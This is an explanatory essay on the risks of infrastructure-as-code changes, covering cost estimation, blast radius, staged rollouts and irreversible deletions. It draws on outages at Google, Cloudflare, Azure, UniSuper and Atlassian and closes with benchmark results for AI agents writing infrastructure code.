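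Developers sometimes notice costs afterwards. *Mining for Cost Awareness in the Infrastructure as Code Artifacts* (2023), which examines how developers write about cost when they save changes, quotes one who had cut 80 per cent from the price of a service that helps teams monitor their spending. The study also tentatively suggests that only a small share of Terraform users consider cost in their code.

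### What a cost estimate can know

Tools can estimate the cost from the code before anyone applies it. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a system that writes Terraform code and attaches an itemized cost sheet. It takes prices from a fixed edition of the provider's catalogue and records which edition it used, so a reviewer can check the sum later. This works well for anything with an hourly price. It would show that a standby copy doubles the cost of the database, and it could show the charge for old versions if the catalogue includes it. It won't show price rises after the catalogue's date.

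Charges that depend on use are harder to predict. *Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code* (Qiao, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) discusses two Amazon tools. Cost Explorer reports what a running system has used, so it can't help with a new one, and it can mislead when the design changes because requests may then take a different path. The Pricing Calculator can price a system that hasn't been built, but the customer has to guess how much each part will be used.

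One tool checks whether a developer's usage estimates are consistent with each other. It turns the infrastructure code into a graph of which resources send requests to which, and writes the relations as equations and inequalities. A solver then determines whether all of them can hold at once. In one example, a developer expects a program that shortens web addresses to receive three kinds of request, 100 million of each per month. Every request reads the database once, so there must be 300 million reads. The tool rejects the developer's estimate of 3 million.

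An error like that would have made the expected charge for reads a hundred times too low, so the check is useful. It took about half a second for each of 1,062 public designs. But it covers only 12 types of AWS resource. The developer also has to specify that each request causes one read, because that depends on the application, not the infrastructure code. Qiao and colleagues couldn't test the check on real usage estimates, which companies rarely publish.

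The solver can't check whether the forecast of 300 million requests is right. If the true number is ten times higher, all the quantities grow together and the equations still hold. Similarly, an estimate can use the correct monthly price for the shop's NAT gateway, $33 plus 4.5 cents per gigabyte, and still be far too low. If the team expects 2,000 gigabytes, the estimate is $123, but if tickets for a famous band go on sale and traffic reaches 20,000 gigabytes, the bill is $933.

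## How far one change reaches

A mistake in infrastructure can affect more users than a mistake in application code. In the ticket shop, an error in the price function makes customers with a discount pay too much, but an error in the routes of `shop-net` can cut the servers off from `orders-db`, so that nobody can buy a ticket. Engineers call the set of systems and users that a faulty change can harm its blast radius.

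A change's blast radius is the number of people it affects. This is separate from severity, which is how badly the change harms each of them, and from likelihood, which is the probability that the change is faulty. For example, a wrong colour on every page of an online shop affects all its customers but hardly bothers them, while a lost order is a serious problem for one customer. Testing before deployment lowers only the likelihood, so a fault that gets past the test still reaches as many people as it would have without the test.

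*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which proposes a safety check for automated repairs, turns blast radius into a number:

> B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the one that action *a* changes. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the action degrades the service. This estimate is the fraction of simulated time in which the service has many more errors or much slower responses than before.

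For example, the shop's main site might have a weight of 1, its receipts page 0.3 and its payment page 0.2. A broken receipt template is certain to degrade only the receipts page and scores 0.3, while a wrong route in `shop-net` degrades all three and scores 1.5. The score is useful for comparing two changes, but it mostly ignores severity, counting a slow service the same as one that is down. It also gives little weight to rarely used services, such as the login page that engineers need when they repair everything else. It can't count a dependency missing from the map of services.

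### Shared parts and fast control planes

Infrastructure changes tend to affect many systems because those systems depend on a few shared parts. An organization's servers share a network. Nearly every request to a cloud provider passes through its identity service, which checks permissions, and programs find each other through DNS. When AWS's automation deleted the addresses for one DynamoDB domain name in October 2025, it broke many services whose own code and settings had not changed.

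Later that month, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the network through which Microsoft delivers websites and applications. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, Azure's web console and thousands of customers' sites.

A backup can also fail when it shares a part with the system it backs up. In February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Some requests then caused the filter to lose capacity, and errors rose for every Gemini model on Google's cloud platform for 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). A customer whose backup was another Gemini model would still have depended on the same filter.

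Configuration also spreads quickly, which makes this worse. Cloudflare uses a component called Quicksilver to send a customer's new DNS record or security rule to 90 per cent of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Customers want this speed, especially when they are under attack. But Cloudflare's engineers used the same component for their own settings, so their mistakes spread just as fast.

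### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage of June 2025 began with a release that had gone well. The program at its centre, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's APIs is authorised and within its quota. Each region runs its own copy and reads policies from its own database, an arrangement that ought to keep a fault in one region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full, which gives this sequence:

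1. On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for some extra quota checks and released it region by region. The code couldn't handle a policy with blank fields. It also ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no region had one yet, so the faulty part never ran during the release.
2. At about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change went into the database. Some of its fields were blank by mistake.
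3. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds, because Google manages quotas globally.
4. In each region, Service Control read the policy, ran the new code, looked for a value that wasn't there and crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.
5. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The code had a "red button", a switch to turn it off, but they needed about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and 40 to apply it everywhere.
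6. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

Google's region-by-region release began two weeks before the crash and tested the new code in production on real traffic, but only with the old policies. The new code first ran with a new policy on 12 June, when that policy reached every region at almost the same moment.

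A rollout tests only the code paths it exercises, so waiting longer may add nothing. Suppose one customer in 10,000 has a setting that triggers a fault. A first stage of 1,000 randomly chosen customers would miss everyone with that setting about nine times in ten. A larger first stage, or a longer wait for more customers to arrive, would improve the odds of finding the fault. At Google, no policy that could trigger the fault existed until the day of the outage, so no first stage could have been large enough to find it.

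According to Google's report, a feature flag would have let engineers catch the fault in staging. A feature flag is a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. But the flag would have helped only if the feature had still been off in most places when the new kind of policy arrived with its blank fields, or if someone had put such a policy into staging. If engineers had turned the flag on everywhere before anyone wrote such a policy, the release would have passed again and the policy would still have crashed every region.

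Google's promise to copy global data in increments is more convincing. It says it will leave enough time to detect problems, even where the business wants the data to be the same everywhere almost at once. With that fix in place, only the first region to receive the blank policy would have crashed. Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that it still lets requests through when one of its checks breaks. That is reasonable for a quota check, where the worst result is that some customers briefly use too much, but a permission check that failed open would let strangers read the shop's receipts.

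Customers had few ways to protect themselves. GitLab, which hosts software projects, runs in three zones so that it can move traffic away from a broken one. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), all three were equally affected, so moving traffic would not have helped. GitLab's engineers couldn't open a support case because Google's web console was down. They also lost some of their measurements, which they kept in Google's storage. Google didn't publish its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

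From outside, the outage looked like several separate faults. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), which used the company's own measurements, found that requests to Spotify mostly failed with a code that means "not authorised". Requests to Fitbit timed out or returned "service unavailable" in some places and succeeded in others. Anyone investigating only one of these symptoms could easily have looked for the cause in the wrong system.

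### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare had two similar outages less than three weeks apart. The first started with a change to database permissions. The change made the database output duplicate entries into a file for Bot Management, the product that detects automated visitors, according to a post-mortem by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025). The file doubled in size and went to every machine in the network. The software that read it had a file size limit and crashed when the file exceeded it.

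According to Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Traces November 18 Outage to Bot Management Feature File Error*, the failures at first came and went every five minutes, depending on whether a good or a bad version of the file was in use. Because the system kept recovering by itself, the problem didn't look much like a broken configuration.

The second outage began with an urgent security fix. Attackers could exploit a weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect larger requests to protect customers who used it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers gradually released a change that raised the amount of each request the firewall holds in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB. During that release, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so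 they turned it off with a second change, which they sent through the global configuration system to all servers within seconds.

They turned the tool off with a "killswitch", which disables a firewall rule quickly. They followed the standard procedure and had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it then try to process the rule's results. It found none and returned an error code, so visitors saw a blank page.

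| | Google, 12 June | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that spread | a policy with blank fields | a data file twice its normal size | a switch to turn off a testing tool |
| Fault waiting in the software | no handling of blank fields | crash when a file exceeds the limit | use of results that might not exist |
| Traffic affected | API requests in every region | core traffic across the network | sites with 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic |
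| Duration | up to 2 h 40 min | about 2 h 10 min | about 25 min |

In December, Cloudflare customers lost service only if they were on its older proxy (the software that passes requests between visitors and websites) and also used a certain set of firewall rules. The newer proxy doesn't have the bug, so the outage affected fewer customers than it might have, partly because Cloudflare was halfway through replacing its software. Nobody had planned that as a protection.

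Cloudflare released new software gradually, first to its employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else. An automatic system reversed the release if measurements got worse. The configuration system skipped these steps and sent changes out instantly. In December, engineers used the gradual system for a change that looked risky and the instant one for a change that looked harmless. They judged the second change by its purpose, but how much it could break depended on which servers received it.

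The December outage also complicates the case for slowing every change down. Killswitches and Google's red button have to work fast, and attackers can act before a gradual rollout finishes. Cloudflare considers near-instant deployment often useful but rarely necessary, which seems right for turning off a testing tool.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare finished its Code Orange reforms in 2026, after the February outage. The central one is a component called Snapstone. According to Cloudflare, Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the servers that have it, and reverses the change if their health worsens. Teams can use Snapstone for any piece of configuration, from a data file like November's to a single switch like December's. Teams could release configuration gradually before, but each had to build much of the tooling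 itself, and many didn't.

Under the second reform, a service that receives configuration it can't use now keeps running on its last good version, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If November's oversized file arrived today, Bot Management should reject it and continue with the old one. If there is no old version, each service has a planned response, which is either to let traffic through with reduced functionality or to refuse it.

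An incident at Microsoft in September 2026 gives some evidence that falling back to an old configuration works. During an overload of Azure's control plane, some gateways that connect customers' offices to the cloud restarted and couldn't fetch their configuration. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last good version from their own disks and reconnected, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The half-hour wait caused much of the damage. Old configuration also has risks. If a company removes a former employee's access and its servers then go back to yesterday's permissions, the former employee regains access.

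Cloudflare has also divided some services into independent copies for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has one copy that handles only free customers, and new versions go there first. Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases of Workers in one week, so gradual releases can still be frequent. However, free customers aren't a random sample, so a fault in a feature that only paying customers use would pass the first stage.

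Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because the November fault caused crashes soon after the file arrived. But the company says only that configuration no longer reaches the whole network instantly "in most cases", so the exceptions still need monitoring.

### Staged rollout as a test in production

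A staged rollout means releasing a change to a small part of the live system first and widening it only while health measurements stay good. It is a test in which the values of the other arguments in the formula are production's own, and some real users bear the cost if it fails. That cost is roughly

> harm ≈ N × s × h × t

where *N* is the number of requests per minute, *s* the share of them exposed to the change, *h* the proportion of those that fail, and *t* the time until the team detects the fault and reverses the change.

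Suppose the ticket shop has grown to many servers and handles 1,000 requests a minute. A wrong setting makes a fifth of the requests it affects fail, and the team needs 10 minutes to fix it. If all servers get the setting, 1,000 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 requests fail. Only 20 fail if the setting affects 1 per cent of the traffic.

That is slightly too good, because a fault takes longer to notice when fewer people meet it. Say an alarm goes off after 20 failed requests, and the team then needs 10 minutes to reverse the change:

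| Share exposed | Failures per minute | Time until the alarm | Failed requests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 6 seconds | 2,020 |
| 10% | 20 | 1 minute | 220 |
| 1% | 2 | 10 minutes | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 100 minutes | 22 |

The alarm goes off only after 20 requests have failed, so those failures happen whatever the size of the stage. The share of requests exposed affects only how many more fail after the alarm. Reducing that share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent prevents 180 failures and adds nine minutes of waiting, which is worthwhile. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent prevents another 18 and adds an hour and a half.

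In the real outages at Cloudflare and Google, most of the time passed after the alarm. Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes into its December outage, prompted by automated alerts, and the reversal reached all its servers 22 minutes later. Google knew the cause after 10 minutes and needed 30 more to turn the code off everywhere. Faster alarms would have helped a little. If Cloudflare had first sent the change to a representative 1 per cent of its servers, the same 25 minutes would have affected about 0.28 per cent of its traffic instead of 28 per cent.

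*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs such tests. A change first goes to a test tier that receives copied traffic, then to a few production machines or a small region, and then more widely. After each stage, the system waits for a set period and compares the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same minutes. Traffic and errors rise and fall during the day, so a fixed limit would flag an ordinary evening peak as a fault. If a check fails, most services go back to the previous version automatically. All of Meta's code and configuration changes have to pass these checks.

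Small stages are a problem here too, because one unlucky minute on a handful of machines can look like a fault. Meta therefore lets teams skip some checks on the smallest stages. After many false alarms, engineers stop investigating. Over a year of work on the checks, Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 random failures found the 2.7 per cent figure only slightly too low. The paper reports that the checks prevent a significant number of incidents each year, but it doesn't give the number or the share of bad changes that pass. The evidence is therefore good that the alarms are worth investigating, but much weaker on how many bad changes the checks miss.

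### When a small first stage gives no warning

KL and colleagues mention slow faults that appear only after hours of traffic, while other releases wait in the queue. Suppose a new setting makes each of the shop's servers write so many logs that its disk fills after 24 hours. The team applies the setting to 1 per cent of servers, then to 10 per cent two hours later, then to all of them two hours after that. By the fourth hour, every server has the setting and every check has passed, because the first disks won't fill for another 20 hours.

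The stages are still of some use. The first servers fail at hour 24 and most of the others at hour 28, so the team has four hours to understand what is happening. It gets no such warning if the trigger reaches all servers at once, as Google's policy did. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats the harm rate *h* as constant.

Other changes can't be tried on 1 per cent of the system first. The shop has one `orders-db` and one `shop-net`. A new database setting applies to the whole database, so *s* is 0 or 1, and the team can only try to detect problems sooner unless it divides the resource beforehand, as Cloudflare did with Workers. The shop could build a second network and move its servers across in groups, but it would pay for two networks during the move, and both would still depend on the same database.

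That dependence also means that a small rollout stage can affect far more than the servers it changes. If one server in a hundred runs a badly written query, it can lock a table that all hundred need. *FIRE* (2026), which deals with experiments connected to production systems, points out that a test can reach shared dependencies even earlier, while the change is still under review and before any rollout limits exposure.

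On 29 September 2026, Microsoft's engineers deployed a new version of one internal service in Azure's Swedish region, which emptied that service's caches at a busy time of day. The service then had to fetch nearly everything from a shared backend, partly because of two other bugs, and traffic to the backend rose to about 20 times normal. Azure's OpenAI service and several related AI services had errors and delays for almost six hours. A health check made the problem worse by marking servers as unhealthy when they couldn't reach the database and restarting them, which left fewer to handle the load.

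Overload is the usual reason why a fault appears only at full scale. Suppose a new version of the shop's software asks a shared service three questions per request where the old one asked one, and the shared service was running at half its capacity. If a share *s* of the servers has the new version, the load as a fraction of capacity is

> 0.5 × (1 + 2s)

Suppose a change triples the load that each server puts on a shared service, which is running at 50 per cent of its capacity. When the change reaches 1 per cent of servers, the load rises to 51 per cent, and at 10 per cent of servers it rises to 60. Users notice no difference at either stage. At half the servers, the load reaches 100 per cent, and a full rollout would need one and a half times what the service can handle. Once the service is overloaded, the errors affect old and new servers alike, so a comparison between the two groups shows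 no difference either. A team can predict the overload from the first two stages by plotting the load against the share of servers changed, but only if it measures the shared service as well as its own. Meta's checks do some of this by automatically including the services that a change is likely to affect.

The September overload that cut off Azure's gateways, a day after the Swedish incident, combined several of these problems. Microsoft normally updates gateways in stages, but a temporary restriction had paused the updates, and when it expired, many resumed within a short time. The gateways all requested configuration from regional control planes, where an earlier change had made each request slower to process. Customers in 33 regions had trouble managing their networks. Staging also failed within the redundant pairs of gateways, which are meant to let one work while the other restarts.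 The system marked the first gateway as healthy before it had its routes back, then restarted the second, and some customers lost their connection.

Microsoft plans to correct the health check so that the second gateway waits until the first has its routes. That will shorten or prevent the next such outage, and the customer is connected again once the routes are back. The harm formula assumes that the harm from every change likewise ends once the change is reversed. But if the shop's faulty change deletes the orders, the harm continues after the team reverses it, and even a first stage of 1 per cent may lose data permanently.

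## Deletions and other changes that cannot be undone

A change is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state soon enough to be useful. Whether a deletion is irreversible therefore depends on what the data can be restored from, and how quickly. If the ticket shop deletes `orders-db`, it loses up to a day of orders if it has a copy from the night before, and four years of orders if it has no copy. A copy that takes three weeks to restore is little use if the shop has tickets to sell for this weekend.

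Restoring a deleted resource's data may also not be enough, because other systems find the resource by its name, address or key. A rebuilt database can hold every order and still be useless if the shop's servers keep connecting to the old address or the key that decrypts the orders is gone. A deletion can also be easy to reverse for one customer and impossible for another, as in Cloudflare's February outage.

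### Old code does not bring back old state

When a new release of the price function has a bug, the team reinstalls the previous release from the file it still has. This restores exactly the program that ran before.

Reverting infrastructure code restores only the desired state. The tool compares the old code with what exists now. If a database of orders has been deleted, the tool plans to create a new one with the right size, software version and network, but without the orders. Once the new database exists, the next plan would show no differences, because the orders were never in the code.

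Application releases can also make changes that can't be undone. If a release runs a migration that deletes a column of phone numbers, reinstalling the old release doesn't bring the numbers back. But most application releases don't delete stored data, whereas infrastructure tools routinely create and delete the databases and disks that hold it.

### A one-line edit to `orders-db`

Suppose the shop manages its database with CloudFormation, and a security review finds that the storage isn't encrypted. A developer changes `StorageEncrypted` from `false` to `true`. In its reference page for databases, AWS lists what an update to each property requires. Changing the memory size causes "some interruptions", but changing the encryption setting requires a replacement, which goes as follows:

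1. CloudFormation creates a second database with encryption switched on. The code doesn't name a snapshot (a saved copy of a database) to restore from, so the new database is empty.
2. CloudFormation points the other resources in the template to the new database.
3. It deletes the old database, together with its automated snapshots.

| | After the replacement | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|
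| Size, software version, network | as before | the code |
| Four years of orders | gone | a manual snapshot, up to the moment someone took it |
| Automated snapshots | gone | possibly AWS's support team |
| Address | new | nothing, so users outside the template need the new one |

Reverting the edit can lose more data. Changing `true` back to `false` also requires a replacement, so CloudFormation creates a third database, also empty, and deletes the second one, along with any orders customers have placed in the meantime.

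The edit would probably pass in staging, because tests that create their own orders also work on an empty database. The preview lists the replacement, so a careful reviewer can catch it, but the documentation is not always reliable. AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources* gives changing the port number as an example of an edit that replaces a database, while the reference page lists the same edit under "some interruptions".

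Taking a manual snapshot first and restoring from it avoids most of the loss, but the restored database then depends on a line in the code that identifies the snapshot. According to the reference page, if someone later removes that line because the restore finished long ago, CloudFormation creates an empty database and deletes the restored one. The same page also says in one place that the line can be deleted after a restore. For this edit, the team would also have to encrypt a copy of the snapshot before restoring, because a database restored from an unencrypted snapshot is itself unencrypted.

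If the code gives the database a fixed name, CloudFormation refuses any update that requires a replacement, which happens to protect the orders. AWS advises specifying a new name if the team wants to go ahead. By default, CloudFormation saves a snapshot of an ordinary database when the whole stack is deleted, so deleting the stack is safer than editing this one line. To get similar protection for a replacement, the team has to set a separate option, described in AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute*.

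When Terraform replaces an object, it destroys the old one before creating the new one unless the code specifies otherwise, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. If a shop is replacing its database and the creation fails, for example because the cloud provider has run out of machines, the shop is left with no database.

### Keys, names and backups

AWS warns that deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted under it unrecoverable, with a few exceptions. This includes encrypted backups, so a shop with ten copies of its orders under one key can lose all ten at once. For ordinary symmetric keys, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, even a customer who supplied the original key material and kept a copy can't recreate a key that decrypts the data, because AWS ties each piece of encrypted data to the particular key that produced it.

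The damage may also appear late. A service that already holds a decrypted working key can keep running until it next needs the main key. AWS doesn't record how much data a key has encrypted, so the customer has to work out from old logs who might still need that key.

For some other types of key, a customer who kept the key material can create an equivalent key, so no data is lost. But the new key has a different identifier, and the customer has to update every access policy that refers to the old one.

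Some names are easier to recover than others. If someone accidentally deletes a role, AWS advises creating another with the same name. CloudFormation can then continue because it tracks roles by name, but a resource it tracks by a unique ID needs a different repair. Names and addresses drawn from a pool shared with other customers are riskier to give up. If the shop deletes its `receipts` bucket, another customer may take the name, and if it releases a public address, the provider may assign it to someone else. Running the shop's code again would then not recover the name or address, even though the code is still correct.

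Providers often delete a database's automatic backups along with the database. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, AWS deletes automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to keep them, but retains manual snapshots and copies in another region. Huawei Cloud's *Will the Backup Data File Be Retained After the RDS DB Instance Is Deleted?* says that automatic backups are deleted and advises customers to make a manual one first. Backups that are deleted with the database protect against a damaged disk or a bad query, but not against deletion of the database.

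AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that the automated backups a customer keeps after deleting a database all eventually expire, on the schedule in force at the time of deletion. CloudFormation sets the retention period to one day by default. AWS's support team may be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days, but the company doesn't promise it.

### UniSuper, 2023 to 2024

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. In May 2024 it lost one of its private clouds, a group of rented machines on Google's VMware service. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to a setting from more than a year earlier.

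In early 2023, Google's staff created UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool, because UniSuper needed capacity in a particular place. They followed the company's control procedures but left one parameter blank, so the system applied a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud, which spanned two zones. UniSuper got no warning, because Google warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

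Blank values also set off Cloudflare's February outage and Google's outage of June 2025, but the damage there came within minutes. UniSuper's private cloud worked correctly for a year. A test that created a private cloud, checked it and deleted it would have passed, even if it had left the cloud running for eleven months. A staged rollout would also have missed the problem unless each stage lasted longer than a year. Reading back every setting after creation and questioning any value that nobody had chosen would have had a better chance of catching it, but only if the system displayed the term.

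Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work. UniSuper's chief executive expected members to be able to log in again from 9 May, at first seeing their balances as of 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

According to Google's account, backups in its own file storage, in the same region, survived the deletion and helped with UniSuper's recovery, along with third-party backup software. The backups in file storage survived because they were in a separate service that the one-year term didn't cover. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) gives a popular but conflicting version, that UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google without a backup at another company. Google has an interest in saying that its own backups survived, but UniSuper (2024)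 refers readers to Google's account as a clarification of the two companies' earlier joint statement.

### What 300 clean trials allow

Suppose the shop's team has tried 300 infrastructure changes and none has failed. If each change fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound mentioned earlier for emulator tests is the value of *p* at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

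> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. A team that makes 50 changes a week could therefore average one failure every two weeks, and its clean record in the trials would still not be very surprising.

The true rate may well be lower than the bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, after a period without failures, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect a 50:50 chance of another failure-free period of the same length. For the shop, that means even odds of a failure within the next 300 changes, or six weeks.

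To show that failures happen less than once in ten years, the shop would need to show a failure rate below one in 26,000 changes, which requires 78,000 trials without a failure. At the 22 minutes and 6.3 cents per test cycle worked out earlier, this would cost only about $4,900 but take more than three years of continuous testing. The trials would also have to be 78,000 different changes, drawn at random from the kinds the shop makes, because repeating one test would provide evidence about only one change.

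The trials must also resemble production. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to predict it in one environment from measurements in another. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that the remaining doubt is then whether the simulation can be trusted. An emulator could run the shop's 78,000 trials in a reasonable time, but it would apply permissions instantly in every trial.

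Medical researchers use the same bound when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm and how long it followed the patients. At UniSuper, the length of follow-up would have mattered most, because watching any number of private clouds for a month each would not have shown what happened after a year.

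### Reversible and irreversible losses

A failure rate of 1 per cent can be acceptable or disastrous, depending on what the failures cost. Suppose the shop makes 2,600 changes a year, 1 per cent fail, and one in a hundred of those failures permanently destroys the orders. An ordinary failure costs $500 in lost sales before the team reverses it, while losing the orders costs $2 million.

| | Reversible failures | Irreversible failures |
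|---|---|---|
| Number per year | about 26 | 0.26 |
| Cost of each | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | about $13,000 | $520,000 |

The irreversible failures are 1 per cent of the total and cause about 98 per cent of the expected loss. Better testing that halved the failure rate would save about $266,000 a year. A backup would not prevent any failures, but if it reduced the loss of the orders to an eight-hour outage costing $20,000, it would save about $515,000 a year.

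These figures are invented, but the comparison holds whenever the gap in cost is much larger than the gap in frequency. It also understates the danger for a small company, because an average makes sense only for losses that the shop can absorb many times over. At 0.26 irreversible failures a year, the chance of at least one within five years is about 73 per cent, and if that failure bankrupts the shop, there are no later years over which to spread the loss.

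Three hundred trials without a failure don't support the assumption that only one failure in a hundred is irreversible. They put the same upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance that a change loses a database as on the chance that it fails at all. A lower figure for lost databases would need other support, such as a rule that prevents most changes from deleting anything.

### Locks, delays and separate copies

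A deletion lock makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone removes the lock. If `orders-db` had been locked, CloudFormation might still have caused an outage by switching the shop to the empty database, but it couldn't have deleted the old database and the orders in it. AWS turns this lock on by default for databases that people create in its web console, but not for those that CloudFormation creates, so a team that follows the recommended practice of defining infrastructure in code starts with less protection.

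Terraform has its own lock, `prevent_destroy`, a line in a resource's code block that makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource. If a developer deletes the whole block for a database, this also deletes the lock, and Terraform destroys the database. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to protect resources from destruction by any means. The reply was that the only sure way is a policy in a system outside Terraform. Even then, a lock on a database doesn't stop a query that empties its tables.

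Delayed deletion makes a resource unusable first and destroys it later. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, during which the customer can cancel. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time that the key is still needed, so AWS suggests setting an alarm that goes off when anything tries to use it. If a shop needs a key only once a year, to open archived accounts for its tax return, 30 days will probably pass without an alarm.

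People can also skip the delay by mistake. In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes software for planning and documenting work, ran a script to remove an old app from its customers' sites. The script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, an option Atlassian kept for legal reasons. TechRadar (2022) reported that staff ran it in permanent-deletion mode by mistake and with the wrong list of identifiers. The list identified whole sites instead of the app. Atlassian says that its API accepted both kinds of identifier without a warning, and that reviewers had checked how the script called the API but not what the identifiers referred to. The script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

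Atlassian had backups from the previous 30 days. But according to Information Age (2022), it had no automated way to restore many customers at once, and it didn't finish restoring them until about two weeks after the deletion. The company then promised delayed deletion across all its systems, with staged rollouts and tested rollback plans for deletions (Atlassian, 2022). It also cut the number of services that can perform deletions, which seems at least as useful, since a service without that ability can't delete anything by running in the wrong mode.

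Separate copies are the most general protection, because they work whatever caused the deletion, but restoring from them can be slow. In May 2023, engineers on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, replaced an outdated library, which required many mechanical edits. Data Center Dynamics reports that a typo in one of them changed a job that cleaned up old database snapshots. The job deleted a whole server instead of one database on it, along with 17 production databases. Microsoft recovered the databases, but the outage lasted more than ten hours. One reason, according to Techzine, was that customers of Azure's database service can't restore a deleted server themselves, so the DevOps team had to wait for Azure's engineers. The databases also had different backup settings.

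How separate a backup needs to be depends on what might go wrong. A manual snapshot survives a forced replacement, and a copy in another region survives the loss of a region. Neither is usable if the provider blocks the customer's account. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a hosting company, and took its infrastructure offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Only a copy with another provider, encrypted with a key that the customer also holds elsewhere, would still be usable after that.

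The shop can test a restore realistically, unlike most properties of an infrastructure change. It can restore last night's snapshot in a separate account, count the orders, connect a server and time the process, without deleting anything in production. The test should be as large as the deletion the shop is preparing for. Atlassian already had a routine for restoring a single customer who had deleted data by accident, so a drill with one customer would have passed.

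## What benchmarks and incidents show about agents

Engineers, or scripts they had written, made most of the changes described so far. AI agents can now make the same changes, issuing commands and reading the results with little or no human input. Evidence on how well they do this includes benchmarks, which give many models the same tasks and count the successes, and reports of damaged live systems. These two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because most benchmarks grade code that nobody runs on a live system, and the code was rarely at fault in the incidents.

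### Code that nobody applies

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on editing existing infrastructure code. The code uses AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets developers describe resources in a language such as Python and converts the result into a CloudFormation template. Each of the 100 tasks has a codebase of about ten files, a written instruction and a set of unit tests. The tests check that the template contains the right resources, permissions and connections, and nothing is sent to AWS.

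The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34 per cent of the tasks in one attempt, and OpenAI's o3 solved 23 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so these scores are out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 64 per cent when it could read the detailed test failures and try again. Tarasova and colleagues warn that some of this gain may be illusory, because the error messages often contained the expected value. A team writing new infrastructure would not have tests that supply the correct values.

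These tests check whether a declaration matches a request, which is enough to grade a model but shows little about what an apply would do. If a task asked for encryption on the ticket shop's `orders-db`, a model could get full marks for the one-line edit that, when applied, replaces the database with an empty one.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) studied why models fail at writing infrastructure code. GPT-4o wrote Terraform code from scratch for 458 descriptions from an older benchmark, IaC-Eval, with the LocalStack emulator in place of AWS. Terraform checked the code first, and a policy program then compared it with the request. Its code passed both checks on 27.1 per cent of the tasks.

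The model's failures produced 774 technical errors, and 94.5 per cent of them involved schemas, the provider's rules about which settings each type of resource has. Most often the model used a setting that isn't allowed (326 errors) or left out a required one (140).

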